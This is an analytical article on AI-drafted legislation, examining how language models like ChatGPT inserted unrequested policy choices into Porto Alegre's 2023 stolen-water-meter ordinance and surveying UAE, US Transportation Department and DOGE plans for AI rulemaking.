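# AI-Drafted Laws and Regulations and the Fixing of Contested Value Judgments

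## How laws are drafted and what it means to fix a value judgment

AI drafting means using a language model to write all or part of a bill, ordinance or regulation, regardless of who edits or adopts the text afterwards. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in response to an instruction (a prompt). In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the journalist Katie McQue describes American state legislators who use these models for research and early drafts, federal agencies that experiment with them, and companies that sell AI drafting tools.

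Laws have to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as who bears a loss, whom the law protects and how much weight to give future harms. An AI model that drafts a whole law may settle some of these questions without being asked to. Whether such a choice can become hard to undo depends partly on how laws are drafted and partly on what "hard to undo" means.

### Kinds of legal text

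A statute is a law passed by a national or state legislature, and is called a bill until it passes. City and county councils pass ordinances, which bind only within their own territory and only on subjects that higher law leaves to them. Regulations are binding rules made by the executive. A statute gives a ministry or agency the power to make them on some subject, through a procedure that American lawyers call rulemaking. Some statutes also let ministers amend statutes by regulation, which British lawyers call Henry VIII powers. The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) requires departments to justify these powers with particular care when a bill would confer them.

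To settle a dispute between parties, a court often has to say what a statute means, and later courts follow that reading or give it weight.

### From policy to statute book

In Britain, a government department first works out its policy and gets the agreement of other ministers. It then sends written instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a central drafting office of about 50 people. The drafters send back clauses, the department comments, and the two sides redraft until they have a final bill. Each House of Parliament gives the bill a first reading without debate, debates its general principles, examines it clause by clause in committee, considers further amendments, and reviews it a final time at third reading. The bill becomes law when it receives Royal Assent.

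In the United States both houses of Congress must pass the bill. It becomes law if the president signs it, if two thirds of each house override a veto, or if the president takes no action for ten days while Congress is in session. Officials then give it a number and publish it, and a separate office sorts its provisions by subject into the United States Code, often splitting one statute among several places. Agency staff, police and company lawyers then apply the text, and judges do so when they disagree.

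The people who want a law and the people who draft it settle most of its substance between them, long before the vote. The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) contains a checklist for these discussions. It covers whether a rule for individuals also applies to corporations, who gets an exception, which agency is in charge, and when the law takes effect and whether it does so for everyone at once. It also covers whether the law should reward compliance or punish violations, and whether any penalty should be criminal or civil. British drafting instructions for a single new criminal offence must cover the forbidden act, the offender's state of mind, the kind of trial, the penalty, any defences, and who has to prove what to which standard.

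Departments leave gaps in their instructions. The drafter can then ask the department or make a best guess, though the UK government guide warns that a wrong guess may mean revising the draft. Leaving a point out of the draft is also a choice, because default rules then apply. For example, a British statute does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. An American statute that directs an agency to act without naming a sum authorises Congress to appropriate unlimited money for it.

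### Who writes the words

Britain is unusual in having one specialist office for government bills. In most other places, departmental lawyers, parliamentary staff or, in some cases, lobbyists more often write the text, according to Westminster Brief's *How Parliament makes laws*. The US House has its own professional drafters. Their head at the time, Ballou (2020), told a House subcommittee that his office is neutral on policy and exists to express members' policies clearly and faithfully. But House rules contain no general requirement that members use the office to draft bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*.

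People other than professional drafters write the first version of much legislative text. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. He added that more senior staff and then the members themselves check those drafts. But Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, said that legislators there and in many other states have no offices and no paid staff. She also said policy staff worry that a lobbyist could give a committee AI-written language that ends up in the bill without any lawyer having read it, though she knew of no case where this had happened. AI drafting should therefore often be compared with the work of an intern or a lobbyist, and only sometimes with that of a neutral professional.

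Even professional drafters do more than transcribe instructions. Jessica de Mounteney, who runs the British drafting office, told Brecknell (2026) that the instructions she gets range from perfectly formed documents to an idea "on the back of a proverbial cigarette packet". When the instructions are that rough, her drafters work out the policy with the department's lawyers and officials. She insists that drafters do not make policy decisions, but she finds the line between a drafting problem and a policy decision "quite indistinct".

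### What a language model does with a short instruction

A short prompt gives a language model brief drafting instructions without the meetings in which a human drafter could clarify them. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and picks among the likely ones. Those likelihoods come from the text it learned from, which includes many laws, and from later training in which its developers reward answers that people rate highly. Statutes usually contain definitions, exemptions, penalties and a starting date, so a model asked for a statute tends to include all of these even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Unless the model stops to ask or leaves a blank, it has to write something wherever the prompt left a point open.

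In *The Death of the Legal Author*, the legal philosophers Rabanos and Spaić (2026) told ChatGPT to act as a legislator and draft a statute "prohibiting the carrying of guns in public places". The version of 27 February 2024, which ran on GPT-4, returned eight sections. The draft defined firearms broadly enough to include air guns and counted places of worship as public places. It exempted licensed security staff on duty, let an unnamed authority grant further exemptions for hunting and sport shooting, and allowed prison sentences for offenders. The model left bracketed blanks for the user to fill in the year, the name of the state, the responsible bodies and the number of days before the law took effect. These blanks were clerical, but the draft had already settled whether a private guard may carry a gun in a shopping centre where a shopkeeper may not.

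That example is more than two years old, and Rabanos and Spaić themselves found the output overly generic. Newer models write longer and better statutes, but a prompt this short leaves just as much for them to fill in. De Mounteney said in January 2026 that language models could not yet do the analysis needed to interrogate a policy proposal, and that her counterparts across the Commonwealth had found the same limit. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly told McQue that a system that predicts a sensible next word does not supply policy judgment. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but how well a system analyses policy has to be tested. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that the exemption for guards ends up in the draft whether or not anyone has weighed it.

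### Value judgments, drafting errors and factual mistakes

A contested value judgment is a choice about what matters, or whose interests count for how much, that informed people disagree on and facts alone cannot settle. The exemption for private guards is an example. Evidence on how often guards stop attacks or shoot the wrong person is relevant, but people who accept all of it can still disagree about whether a mall owner should be able to buy armed protection that customers may not carry themselves. Such a judgment is an unrequested choice if it appears in a draft and the person who gave the instruction did not ask for it.

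A drafting error is a different kind of fault, and the same gun statute seems to contain one. The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel treats "includes, but is not limited to" as redundant, because "includes" alone leaves a list open. It warns that if a drafter uses the long phrase in some places, readers may think the lists without it are limited to the items named. ChatGPT used the long phrase when it defined a public place and plain "includes" when it defined carrying. A defence lawyer could argue that "carrying" therefore covers only the situations listed. Presumably nobody intended that, and any competent drafter would fix the wording once someone pointed it out.

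Factual mistakes are different because evidence can correct them. Some are mistakes about the law. De Mounteney's office sometimes has to explain to a department that it has misunderstood the current law and that the change it wants would make no difference.

In practice, the categories are hard to separate. Identifying a drafting error means comparing the text with what its sponsor wanted, but this is often impossible for an unrequested choice because the sponsor had no view on the point. According to Rabanos and Spaić, the legal theorist Francesca Poggi distinguishes a legislature's intention to approve a certain text from its intention to approve that text as the expression of a particular rule. Members who vote for a 20-page bill surely have the first intention, but it is doubtful that they have the second for many of its clauses, and this was true before language models existed.

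### Three strengths of "fixed"

Every value judgment enacted in a law is fixed in the weak sense that it is in force. It binds people today, but the legislature could replace it next month.

A clause can also be hard to change, because replacing it takes time, attention, and the agreement of several people or bodies who can each block the change (veto points). Political scientists speak of path dependence when early decisions alter the likelihood of later ones, so that the outcome depends on the order of events. A clause that people have planned around for twenty years is harder to repeal than it was in its first week, even if its wording and the formal repeal procedure are the same.

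Value lock-in is a much more extreme case, in which a set of values stays in control for a very long time because the means of revising it have been weakened or lost. The idea comes from longtermist philosophy, which holds that most of what matters lies in the very long-run future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) described a "Value Lock-In view" on which some coming technology will let the people alive at that time keep their values in control indefinitely. He associated the view mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the technology is AI that exceeds human intelligence. He also thought it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time in history.

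William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the term "value lock-in" to a wider public. It compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called it contentious that society is now malleable, that people can shape future values, and that history moves from an early malleable period to a later rigid one. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill had conflated two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over and forbids deviation. In the other, decentralised competition leaves the fittest values most common. Laws that spread from one legislature to another resemble the competitive process more closely, if they resemble either.

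MacAskill later found the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he adopted a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. Since "sharply" has no precise threshold, he concluded that no clear line separates lock-in from other path dependence. He also pointed out that lock-in can occur even if those in power could change course, as long as they never will. His examples are far more extreme than an ordinary gun statute. In one that involves a legal text, a dominant world power builds an AI system to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the system in several places, and reloads the original to check that later systems have not drifted.

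### The chain from draft to entrenchment

A model's unrequested choice becomes hard to change only if several things happen, roughly in this order, and any of them may not happen.

1. The choice enters the draft. It does not if the instruction already covers the point, or if the model asks or leaves a blank.
2. It survives review. A staff member, a professional drafter or a committee may notice it and take it out; Calo sees plenty of chances to edit along the way.
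3. The legislature enacts it, or an agency adopts it in a regulation. Plenty of bills die first. A Massachusetts bill that a state senator wrote with ChatGPT's help in 2023 had still not come to a vote when Rabanos and Spaić wrote.
4. It resists amendment. Sometimes the law changes almost at once: de Mounteney spent three years consolidating British health service law into some 500 pages, and told Brecknell that within a year or two policy had changed and new sections were going in between hers.
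5. Courts build on it. They may never get a case, or they may read the clause narrowly or strike it down.
6. Other legislatures copy it. They may equally write their own text, or copy the law and drop the clause.

These steps can happen in a different order. For example, a neighbouring state can copy a statute before any court has interpreted it. At least one AI-written text has passed through the first three steps without the people voting on it knowing its origin. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an ordinance that ChatGPT had written.

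If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one choice in 64 would get through all six. This figure is only an illustration, and the steps are probably not independent. If nobody noticed a clause in review, it may well be that nobody will think to amend it, and a lawsuit over a clause may also draw the legislature's attention to it.

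## The Porto Alegre ordinance and other laws drafted by language models

In June 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance about stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously that October, without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The law is short and deals with a minor cost. But the council's records contain the prompt, ChatGPT's articles, the staff's edits and the final text, so readers can distinguish the choices the councillor asked for from the ones he didn't.

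### The prompt and the draft

The councillor, Ramiro Rosário, used the default free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* printed his entire prompt in English. He asked for a municipal law that "prohibits the Municipal Water and Sewage Department from charging the owner of the property" for replacing a stolen meter, and he specified that the bill should originate in the legislature, not the executive.

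Press reports differ on the length of the prompt. Gazeta's *Lei redigida por ChatGPT é aprovada por unanimidade em Porto Alegre*, which carried a report from the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* put it at 289 characters. The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT* and Scottish Legal News put it at about 250. The Portuguese wording in the records of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has 49 words and 287 characters, or 239 without spaces, so the reporters may have counted differently.

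ChatGPT returned eight articles and a justification, the statement of reasons that accompanies a Brazilian bill. Rosário's office copied the text unchanged into the council's electronic system on 7 June. The justification broke off mid-sentence because the model had reached its output limit. According to Global Voices, Rosário did not notice this until the council's legislative drafting section told him, which suggests he had not read the text to the end before filing it. He then asked ChatGPT for a shorter version, according to A Gazeta. But the justification his office sent on 21 June was longer. It repeated the first one almost word for word, finished the broken sentence and added a closing paragraph.

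### Through the council

The drafting section returned a revised bill on 23 June, saying it had corrected the spelling and brought the draft into line with good legislative technique. A Gazeta reports that the section did not object to the content of any article or suspect that AI had written the bill. The official who handled the bill suggested inserting the new rules into a 1987 law on the city's water and sewage services, which ChatGPT had not mentioned.

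The council's lawyers then concluded, in an opinion of 20 July (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23*, 2023), that the city had the power to pass such a law and that a councillor could propose it. They addressed only legal questions and left the merits to the elected members.

On 22 August the Constitution and Justice Committee approved the bill by seven votes to none. Its rapporteur wrote in the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) that the committee's role was only to review whether a bill complied with the constitution, the law and the council's rules. Rosário was the committee's vice-chair and voted for his own bill. The Brasilians reports that several committees examined it, while A Gazeta mentions only this one.

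That left the full council of 36 members to consider whether the law was a good idea, and it voted unanimously in favour on 18 October. The Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), the wording that members approved afterwards, makes no substantive changes to the bill Rosário had filed after the staff revision. Mayor Sebastião Melo signed the law on 23 November, and it took effect on publication.

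None of these stages included a check on who had written the text. A bill written by an intern or a lobbyist could have passed in the same way, so the case is better evidence about the council's procedure than about whether ChatGPT's writing is unusually hard to detect. The subject probably also helped the bill pass, since few councillors would want to vote for charging people to replace stolen meters.

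### Disclosure and reaction

On 29 November, six days after the mayor signed the ordinance, Rosário revealed what he had done. He told the Associated Press, whose report Fox News carried, that the council would certainly not have put the proposal to a vote had it known, and that he wanted to start a debate. By his own account, he withheld the text's origin because it mattered to his colleagues. The unanimous vote shows that members accepted the wording, but it is little evidence of whether they would have accepted the method.

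The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called the episode a "dangerous precedent", though he accepted that no rule forbade it. According to Global Voices, he worried that more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. But the council's legislative director, Luiz Afonso de Melo Peres, told Folha that the bill had arrived in good shape and that he saw no reason to question the law. In his view, the councillor's signature makes the text valid, however the councillor produced it.

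Rosário's defence was that councillors often copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with the laws available online. This is a fair point about originality, but a councillor who copies from another city can ask that city how the law has worked. Rosário had no such city to ask about the 30-day deadline ChatGPT gave him, and GPT-3.5 could have assembled that clause from many laws or from none in particular.

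### What the prompt asked for and what ChatGPT added

The Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023), the enacted text, includes a deadline for replacing a stolen meter and relief from water bills if the city misses it, as some press accounts mentioned. The table compares the prompt, ChatGPT's eight articles, and the law as the council passed it. "Department" means the water and sewage department (DMAE).

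| Subject | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for a new meter | Yes | Department may not charge the property owner | Department may not charge the user of the service |
| Who pays instead | Implied | Department replaces the meter and pays for it | Department bears all costs of installing and maintaining the new meter |
| Reporting the theft | No | Owner must report at once with all necessary information | User must do the same |
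| Deadline | No | Department must replace the meter within 30 days of the report | Same |
| Missed deadline | No | Owner owes no water bills for the time the meter is missing | Department may not charge the tariff for periods without metering |
| Negligence | No | Department may charge if the theft resulted from the owner's poor security | Department may charge only if someone proves the user's negligence |
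| Further rules | No | Department may issue them | Deleted |
| Starting date | No | On publication | On publication |

The first article carries out the prompt, and the second follows closely from it, because somebody has to pay for the new meter. The other six go beyond the prompt. A starting date is standard in a statute, and the duty to report a theft is hardly controversial. The deadline, the bill relief and the exception for negligence matter more, because each moves money between the department and its customers.

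The thirty-day deadline is a compromise between a household's interest in a quick repair and the department's interest in organising its work cheaply. Ten or sixty days would also have been defensible. Neither the prompt nor the justification contains any evidence about how long a replacement takes in Porto Alegre, and the only reason given in the justification is that a deadline would make the service quicker.

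The natural reading of the law is that if the department misses the 30-day deadline, it cannot charge the household for any of the time without a meter, including the first 30 days. A household that gets its new meter on day 31 therefore owes nothing for that period, while one that gets it on day 29 can still receive a bill, perhaps an estimated one. ChatGPT's justification assumed that the theft would leave people without drinking water, in which case there would be little to bill for. But the law also waives the bill when water keeps flowing through an unmetered pipe, so the household can use as much as it likes and the department's other customers presumably cover the cost.

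Rosário did notice this clause. He told Folha that it was a good idea and that he had kept it although it wasn't his. He hadn't requested the bill relief, but as an elected politician he took responsibility for it, which is roughly what one would want. His colleagues could not have known that the idea came from a model, though they could read the clause and judge it for themselves.

Rosário asked for a ban on charging owners, without exceptions, but ChatGPT added an exception for negligence, which lets the department charge people who failed to take adequate security measures. The law does not define "adequate". A household without a front gate might be judged negligent or merely poor. ChatGPT's seventh article would have expressly allowed the department to issue further rules, which could have included a definition, but the drafting section deleted that article. This leaves the department,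 and perhaps eventually a court, to decide which measures are adequate.

### What the human editors changed

The drafting section edited ChatGPT's text, so reports that ChatGPT wrote the law "entirely" are slightly wrong. The section deleted an article and replaced the property owner with the user of the service throughout the operative text. Both Rosário's prompt and ChatGPT's draft had mentioned only owners. The new wording appears to protect tenants who pay their own water bills, and it also makes the tenant's negligence relevant instead of the owner's. The drafters presented this edit as a matter of technique and may only have wanted to match the vocabulary of the 1987 law, but it changed whom the law protects.

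The staff also changed ChatGPT's clause allowing the department to charge negligent owners, so that it may charge them only in proven cases. They made the department responsible for maintaining the new meter, whereas the draft had covered replacing it and paying for it. The human drafters therefore made unrequested choices too, but on a smaller scale. ChatGPT supplied the deadline, the relief and the exception in a single pass, and the staff then adjusted them.

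ChatGPT had drafted a free-standing municipal law, but the drafters inserted its text into the 1987 law. That law is a "complementary law", which needs the votes of an absolute majority of all councillors, or 19 of Porto Alegre's 36. If repeal needs the same majority as enactment, as seems likely, the drafters' choice, rather than the use of AI, made ChatGPT's clauses a little harder to remove than they would have been in an ordinary ordinance.

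### A second run of the same prompt

When Folha's reporters entered Rosário's prompt into ChatGPT, they got a broadly similar bill, but it had two fewer articles and lacked the 30-day deadline and the relief from water bills. Its justification was 60 per cent shorter.

This is only one rerun, and the reporters may have used a different version of the model. But a language model picks among likely continuations, so two runs of the same prompt can easily produce different laws. Rosário did not ask for the bill relief in his instruction. If he had run the prompt again, Porto Alegre might well have got a law without it, and he would have had no reason to notice the omission. A human drafter's choices can also be arbitrary, but the council could have asked a human drafter why they chose 30 days.

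The rerun is also evidence against the worry that a model would put the same choice into every law on a subject, since the deadline appeared in only one of the two runs. Two runs are far too few to estimate how often the model would include it.

### Who should pay for a stolen meter

The main value judgment in the ordinance is whether a household that suffers a theft should bear the cost or share it with everyone who pays for water. Rosário made that judgment himself, and it was the point of his prompt.

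The measure also changed the existing rule. The council's lawyers noted that responsibility normally falls on the user of the service, who has a duty to look after equipment the department has entrusted to him. They cited three decisions by courts in the state of Rio Grande do Sul between 2019 and 2021. In their view, the council could pass a law shifting the responsibility to the public body, but whether it should do so was outside their remit.

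Both sides have decent arguments. A household can only partly protect a meter, especially one near the street, while the department chooses the model, the casing and often the position. Spreading the loss over all customers also costs each of them very little. But customers who have paid for a locked box then subsidise those who haven't, and people who lose nothing from a theft have less reason to prevent one. Figures on thefts and the price of locked boxes would help, but the council would still have to judge how much a careful household owes a careless or unlucky one. ChatGPT came up with the negligence exception, which is a compromise between these positions.

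The justification dealt with the question much more quickly. In Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), the bill as filed, ChatGPT's text states that charging owners may be unfair because the department is responsible for the security of public property. A paragraph later, it describes the burden on owners as unjust, without the "may". This assumes the answer to the disputed question, and as an account of the existing law it conflicts with what the council's own lawyers wrote six weeks later. A councillor who read the justification but not the lawyers' document would have thought that the law merely made the department do what it already had to do.

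ChatGPT wrote the statement of reasons as if the courts' rule did not exist. A human assistant would also have argued for the bill, since a statement of reasons is advocacy, but one who had looked up the case law would probably have argued that the rule was unfair.

### After enactment

The Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre soon returned to the 1987 water law. Its *LC 1002* amended several articles, including the one on reduced tariffs for low-income households that use little water, but left article 20-A, the meter provision, unchanged. This is weak evidence that the provision will last, because the amendment was mainly about prices and members may not have thought about stolen meters.

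In 2025 Porto Alegre's city government obtained authority to grant an outside operator a concession for sanitation services, excluding the raw-water intake and treatment that the department already runs. This may indirectly affect Article 20-A, which names the department as responsible for the cost of a stolen meter. If a private operator took over the meters, someone would have to decide whether the duty passed to the operator and whether it could recover the cost through its tariffs. The concession contract could settle this, or the council could amend the article.

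ChatGPT's additions could still be law without having affected anyone. Their effect depends on how many meters thieves take each year, how often the department misses the deadline for replacing them, how much revenue it then gives up, and how often it accuses a customer of negligence. If the department replaces every meter within a week, the bill relief has no effect. The case shows that a model's unrequested choices became fixed in the weakest sense described in the previous section, by coming into force.

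### American cases

In the United States, legislators who used ChatGPT tended to be open about it. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution calling on Congress to pay attention to AI. The model may have chosen which benefits and risks to list, but a resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and does not change anyone's legal rights, so the case is weak evidence about entrenchment.

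In the same year, Massachusetts State Senator Barry Finegold sponsored S.31, a proposed binding law to regulate generative AI models. He disclosed in its title that he had drafted it with ChatGPT's help, so legislators could take its origin into account, which Rosário had wanted to avoid. According to Global Voices, Finegold said that ChatGPT produced "70 percent of what we needed". The figure is only his impression, but it suggests that someone in his office compared the draft with what he wanted and wrote the rest. The bill had not come to a vote when Rabanos and Spaić discussed it.

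Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, reportedly used ChatGPT to write the definition in a 2024 state law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. This was a narrower use than Rosário's because the model wrote one provision rather than a whole bill, which gives a sponsor far less text to check.

Definitions can still contain a good deal of policy. A definition of a deepfake may cover only recordings made to deceive, or it may also cover satire and harmless imitation. The broader the definition, the more it favours the person in the recording over the person who made it. Kolodin asked for a definition, but any particular limit within it could have been his idea or ChatGPT's. Finding out which would require the prompt and the model's first answer, the same kinds of records that Porto Alegre's council kept.

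## Government programmes to write and revise law with AI

Rosário, Finegold and Kolodin each used ChatGPT on their own initiative, for a single text. Since 2025 some governments have planned to use AI routinely, on existing law as well as new bills and rules. The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plan. In the United States, one federal department wants to use AI to write rules faster, a federal cost-cutting team wanted to use it to abolish half of all federal rules, and Virginia has ordered its agencies to use a private company's software. Most of the evidence comes from announcements, slide presentations and officials' remarks, so it shows more about what the promoters want than about what the systems have done.

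### The United Arab Emirates

On 14 April 2025 the UAE government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones. It created a cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to oversee the work. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the government would build a database of its laws, link it to court judgments and data from public services, and use it to track how laws affect society. AI would then suggest updates. The Decoder reports that these suggestions would come regularly and that officials also wanted to compare the country's laws with international norms.

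Officials projected that the system would make the legislative cycle up to 70 per cent faster, mostly by automating analysis, drafting and implementation. This is a target, and "up to" allows for much smaller savings. To cut a ten-month process to three months, consultation and the decision itself would also have to get shorter, unless the automated steps currently take up at least seven of those months.

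In January 2026 the government launched a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The state news agency WAM (2026) reported that the cabinet's secretariat developed it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Emirati AI group G42. PwC's senior partner for the Middle East said the firm was helping to design the system, so PwC, at least, has a commercial interest in the plan.

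The main proposal is a "digital twin", a live model of all UAE law. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, it would include legislation, regulations and case law, including those of the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Officials could ask which laws apply to a situation or how a planned law would interact with existing ones. The system would look for gaps, conflicts and redundancies, draft legislation within parameters that people set, and measure each new law's effects against defined metrics. Policymakers could respond with guidance or "local adjustments" to the law. WAM adds that the digital twin would also propose amendments, connect to enforcement and the courts, and simulate effects on the economy and society.

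The white paper reserves decisions to humans "at every critical point from data to decision". The effect of this depends on which points count as critical. Approving the final text of a law surely does, but choosing the metric that makes a law look unsuccessful, or discarding a possible amendment before any official sees it, might be treated as technical work. The white paper also ranks legislative coherence and clarity above "faster law", although the government has continued to advertise the speed.

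By November 2026, nineteen months after the announcement, the government had an office and a white paper, but the system was still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) covers a speech in Dubai by Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who runs the cabinet's secretariat. She said the government hoped to release the system in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. She also repeated the 70 per cent target, which remains a forecast because the intended users do not yet have the system. The inputs had grown to include public opinion and real-time monitoring of changes around the world, and specialists were to review the drafts.

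The plan is part of a wider push to use AI in government. Mondaq reports that in April 2026 the cabinet set a goal of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. In June the country's vice-president approved a new authority for AI and data. It absorbs three bodies, but not the Regulatory Intelligence Office.

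### Faster rules at the US Transportation Department

American agencies normally make a regulation by publishing a proposed rule, inviting public comments, and then issuing a final rule with a justification. The proposed and final rule documents each contain a long explanatory preamble and a usually shorter text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds people.

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. ProPublica reported the plan and the demonstration in January 2026, drawing on internal records and interviews with six employees. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled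 that the document seemed to lack the text for the Code of Federal Regulations.

If the employee remembered correctly, the demonstration left out the legally binding text. In Porto Alegre, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote both the articles and the justification, and Rosário's prompt was much more specific than a few keywords. The presenter's estimate may be reasonable as a share of the pages, since preambles are long and, in his reported words, mostly "word salad". But the remaining 10 or 20 per cent could include who must comply, by when, and with what exceptions.

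At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a timetable of 30 days for taking a rule from an idea to a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first draft. According to the meeting notes, he also said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

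Zerzan's standard is a value judgment, because it weighs speed against the harm from mistakes. The case for speed is stronger than his phrasing suggests. Complex federal rules can take years, and if a rule would prevent ten deaths a year, a two-year delay means twenty more deaths. But a mistake in a rule on gas pipelines or trains that carry toxic chemicals can also kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" do the rulemaking. He said the plan did not exist when he left in August 2025, so he was judging it as an outsider.

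Human employees would check the drafts, and one attendee took the presenter to mean that their job would be proofreading. Ascher (2026) goes further in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, arguing that officials want language models to make policy, not merely to support the people who do. This fits the demonstration, since a few keywords leave nearly everything to the model. But the department's rule writers might not work this way. They could give Gemini ten pages of instructions, as a British department does with its drafters, which would leave the model far fewer choices.

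Zerzan called the U.S. Department of Transportation the "point of the spear" and the first agency "fully enabled" to draft rules with AI. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies, and two of them were sceptical of Zerzan's claim. One said, "I think it's very much a marketing thing." The department's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025), which predates the demonstration by about two months, also casts doubt on the claim. The department's own assessment had found a gap in the core technical capabilities it needed to use AI at scale.

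The one reported product is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was unpublished at the time of the report. A DOT employee who had been briefed told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft it. The rule may have come out since without outsiders being able to recognise it. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that US agencies are now using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings. She thinks AI can legitimately help, but calls policy decisions "human terrain". She also points out that the public never knew which employees wrote a given rule or whether an outside interest had supplied the wording; AI makes this existing problem worse.

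The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), published in April and in force since 27 May, sets new procedures for the department's own rulemaking. Two of them affect Zerzan's timetable. A rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year needs an additional round of public notice, which faster drafting does not shorten. For each significant new regulation, the department must also identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke, as a presidential order already required, so writing such regulations much faster would require finding repeals much faster. A task force recommends the repeals to the Secretary of Transportation.

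### The DOGE plan to cut half of federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, wanted AI to help choose what to repeal. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked DOGE presentation that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the presentation, the software would draft all the necessary documents for lawyers to edit.

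DOGE pitched one such tool, SweetREX, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer. Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate, developed it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the process, based on documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The tool would process all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping each one, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision.

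Officials set the criteria for selecting rules to repeal. These included whether a rule imposed costs on private enterprise, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, according to *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), an investigation by the news site the Lever that ran in Jacobin. Elizabeth Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that the tool could also draft the proposed rule for a repeal, analyse the public comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. Skerry works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, but her description largely agrees with the released documents.

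HUD's staff kept the final say, but the instructions favoured deletion. Employees were to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and had to enter reasons in a spreadsheet only if they disagreed. If an employee had to review 500 recommendations in a week and was unsure about 50 of them, those 50 would count as deletions unless she found time to argue against each one. With the opposite default, the same tool and the same formal authority would have led to all 50 being kept.

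DOGE claimed that the SweetREX tool would cut the time for rulemaking by at least 90 per cent. It estimated in a presentation that people now need about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, and that SweetREX would reduce this to 2.4 hours. The 36-hour figure looks doubtful because it allows about 1.3 seconds per comment. It could only be right if nearly all the comments were copies of a few form letters, or if staff read a small sample. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the process often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly.

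It is unclear whether the SweetREX tool led to any repeal. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported, following the Washington Post, that DOGE had already used AI to remove 1,083 HUD regulations. That number comes from a DOGE presentation and is best read as a count of recommendations, since a rule recommended for deletion stays in force until the agency completes a repeal. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither they nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal, show whether HUD rescinded any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. HUD did not answer questions about the tool and does not list it in its inventory of AI uses.

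### Sorting comments and drafting amendments

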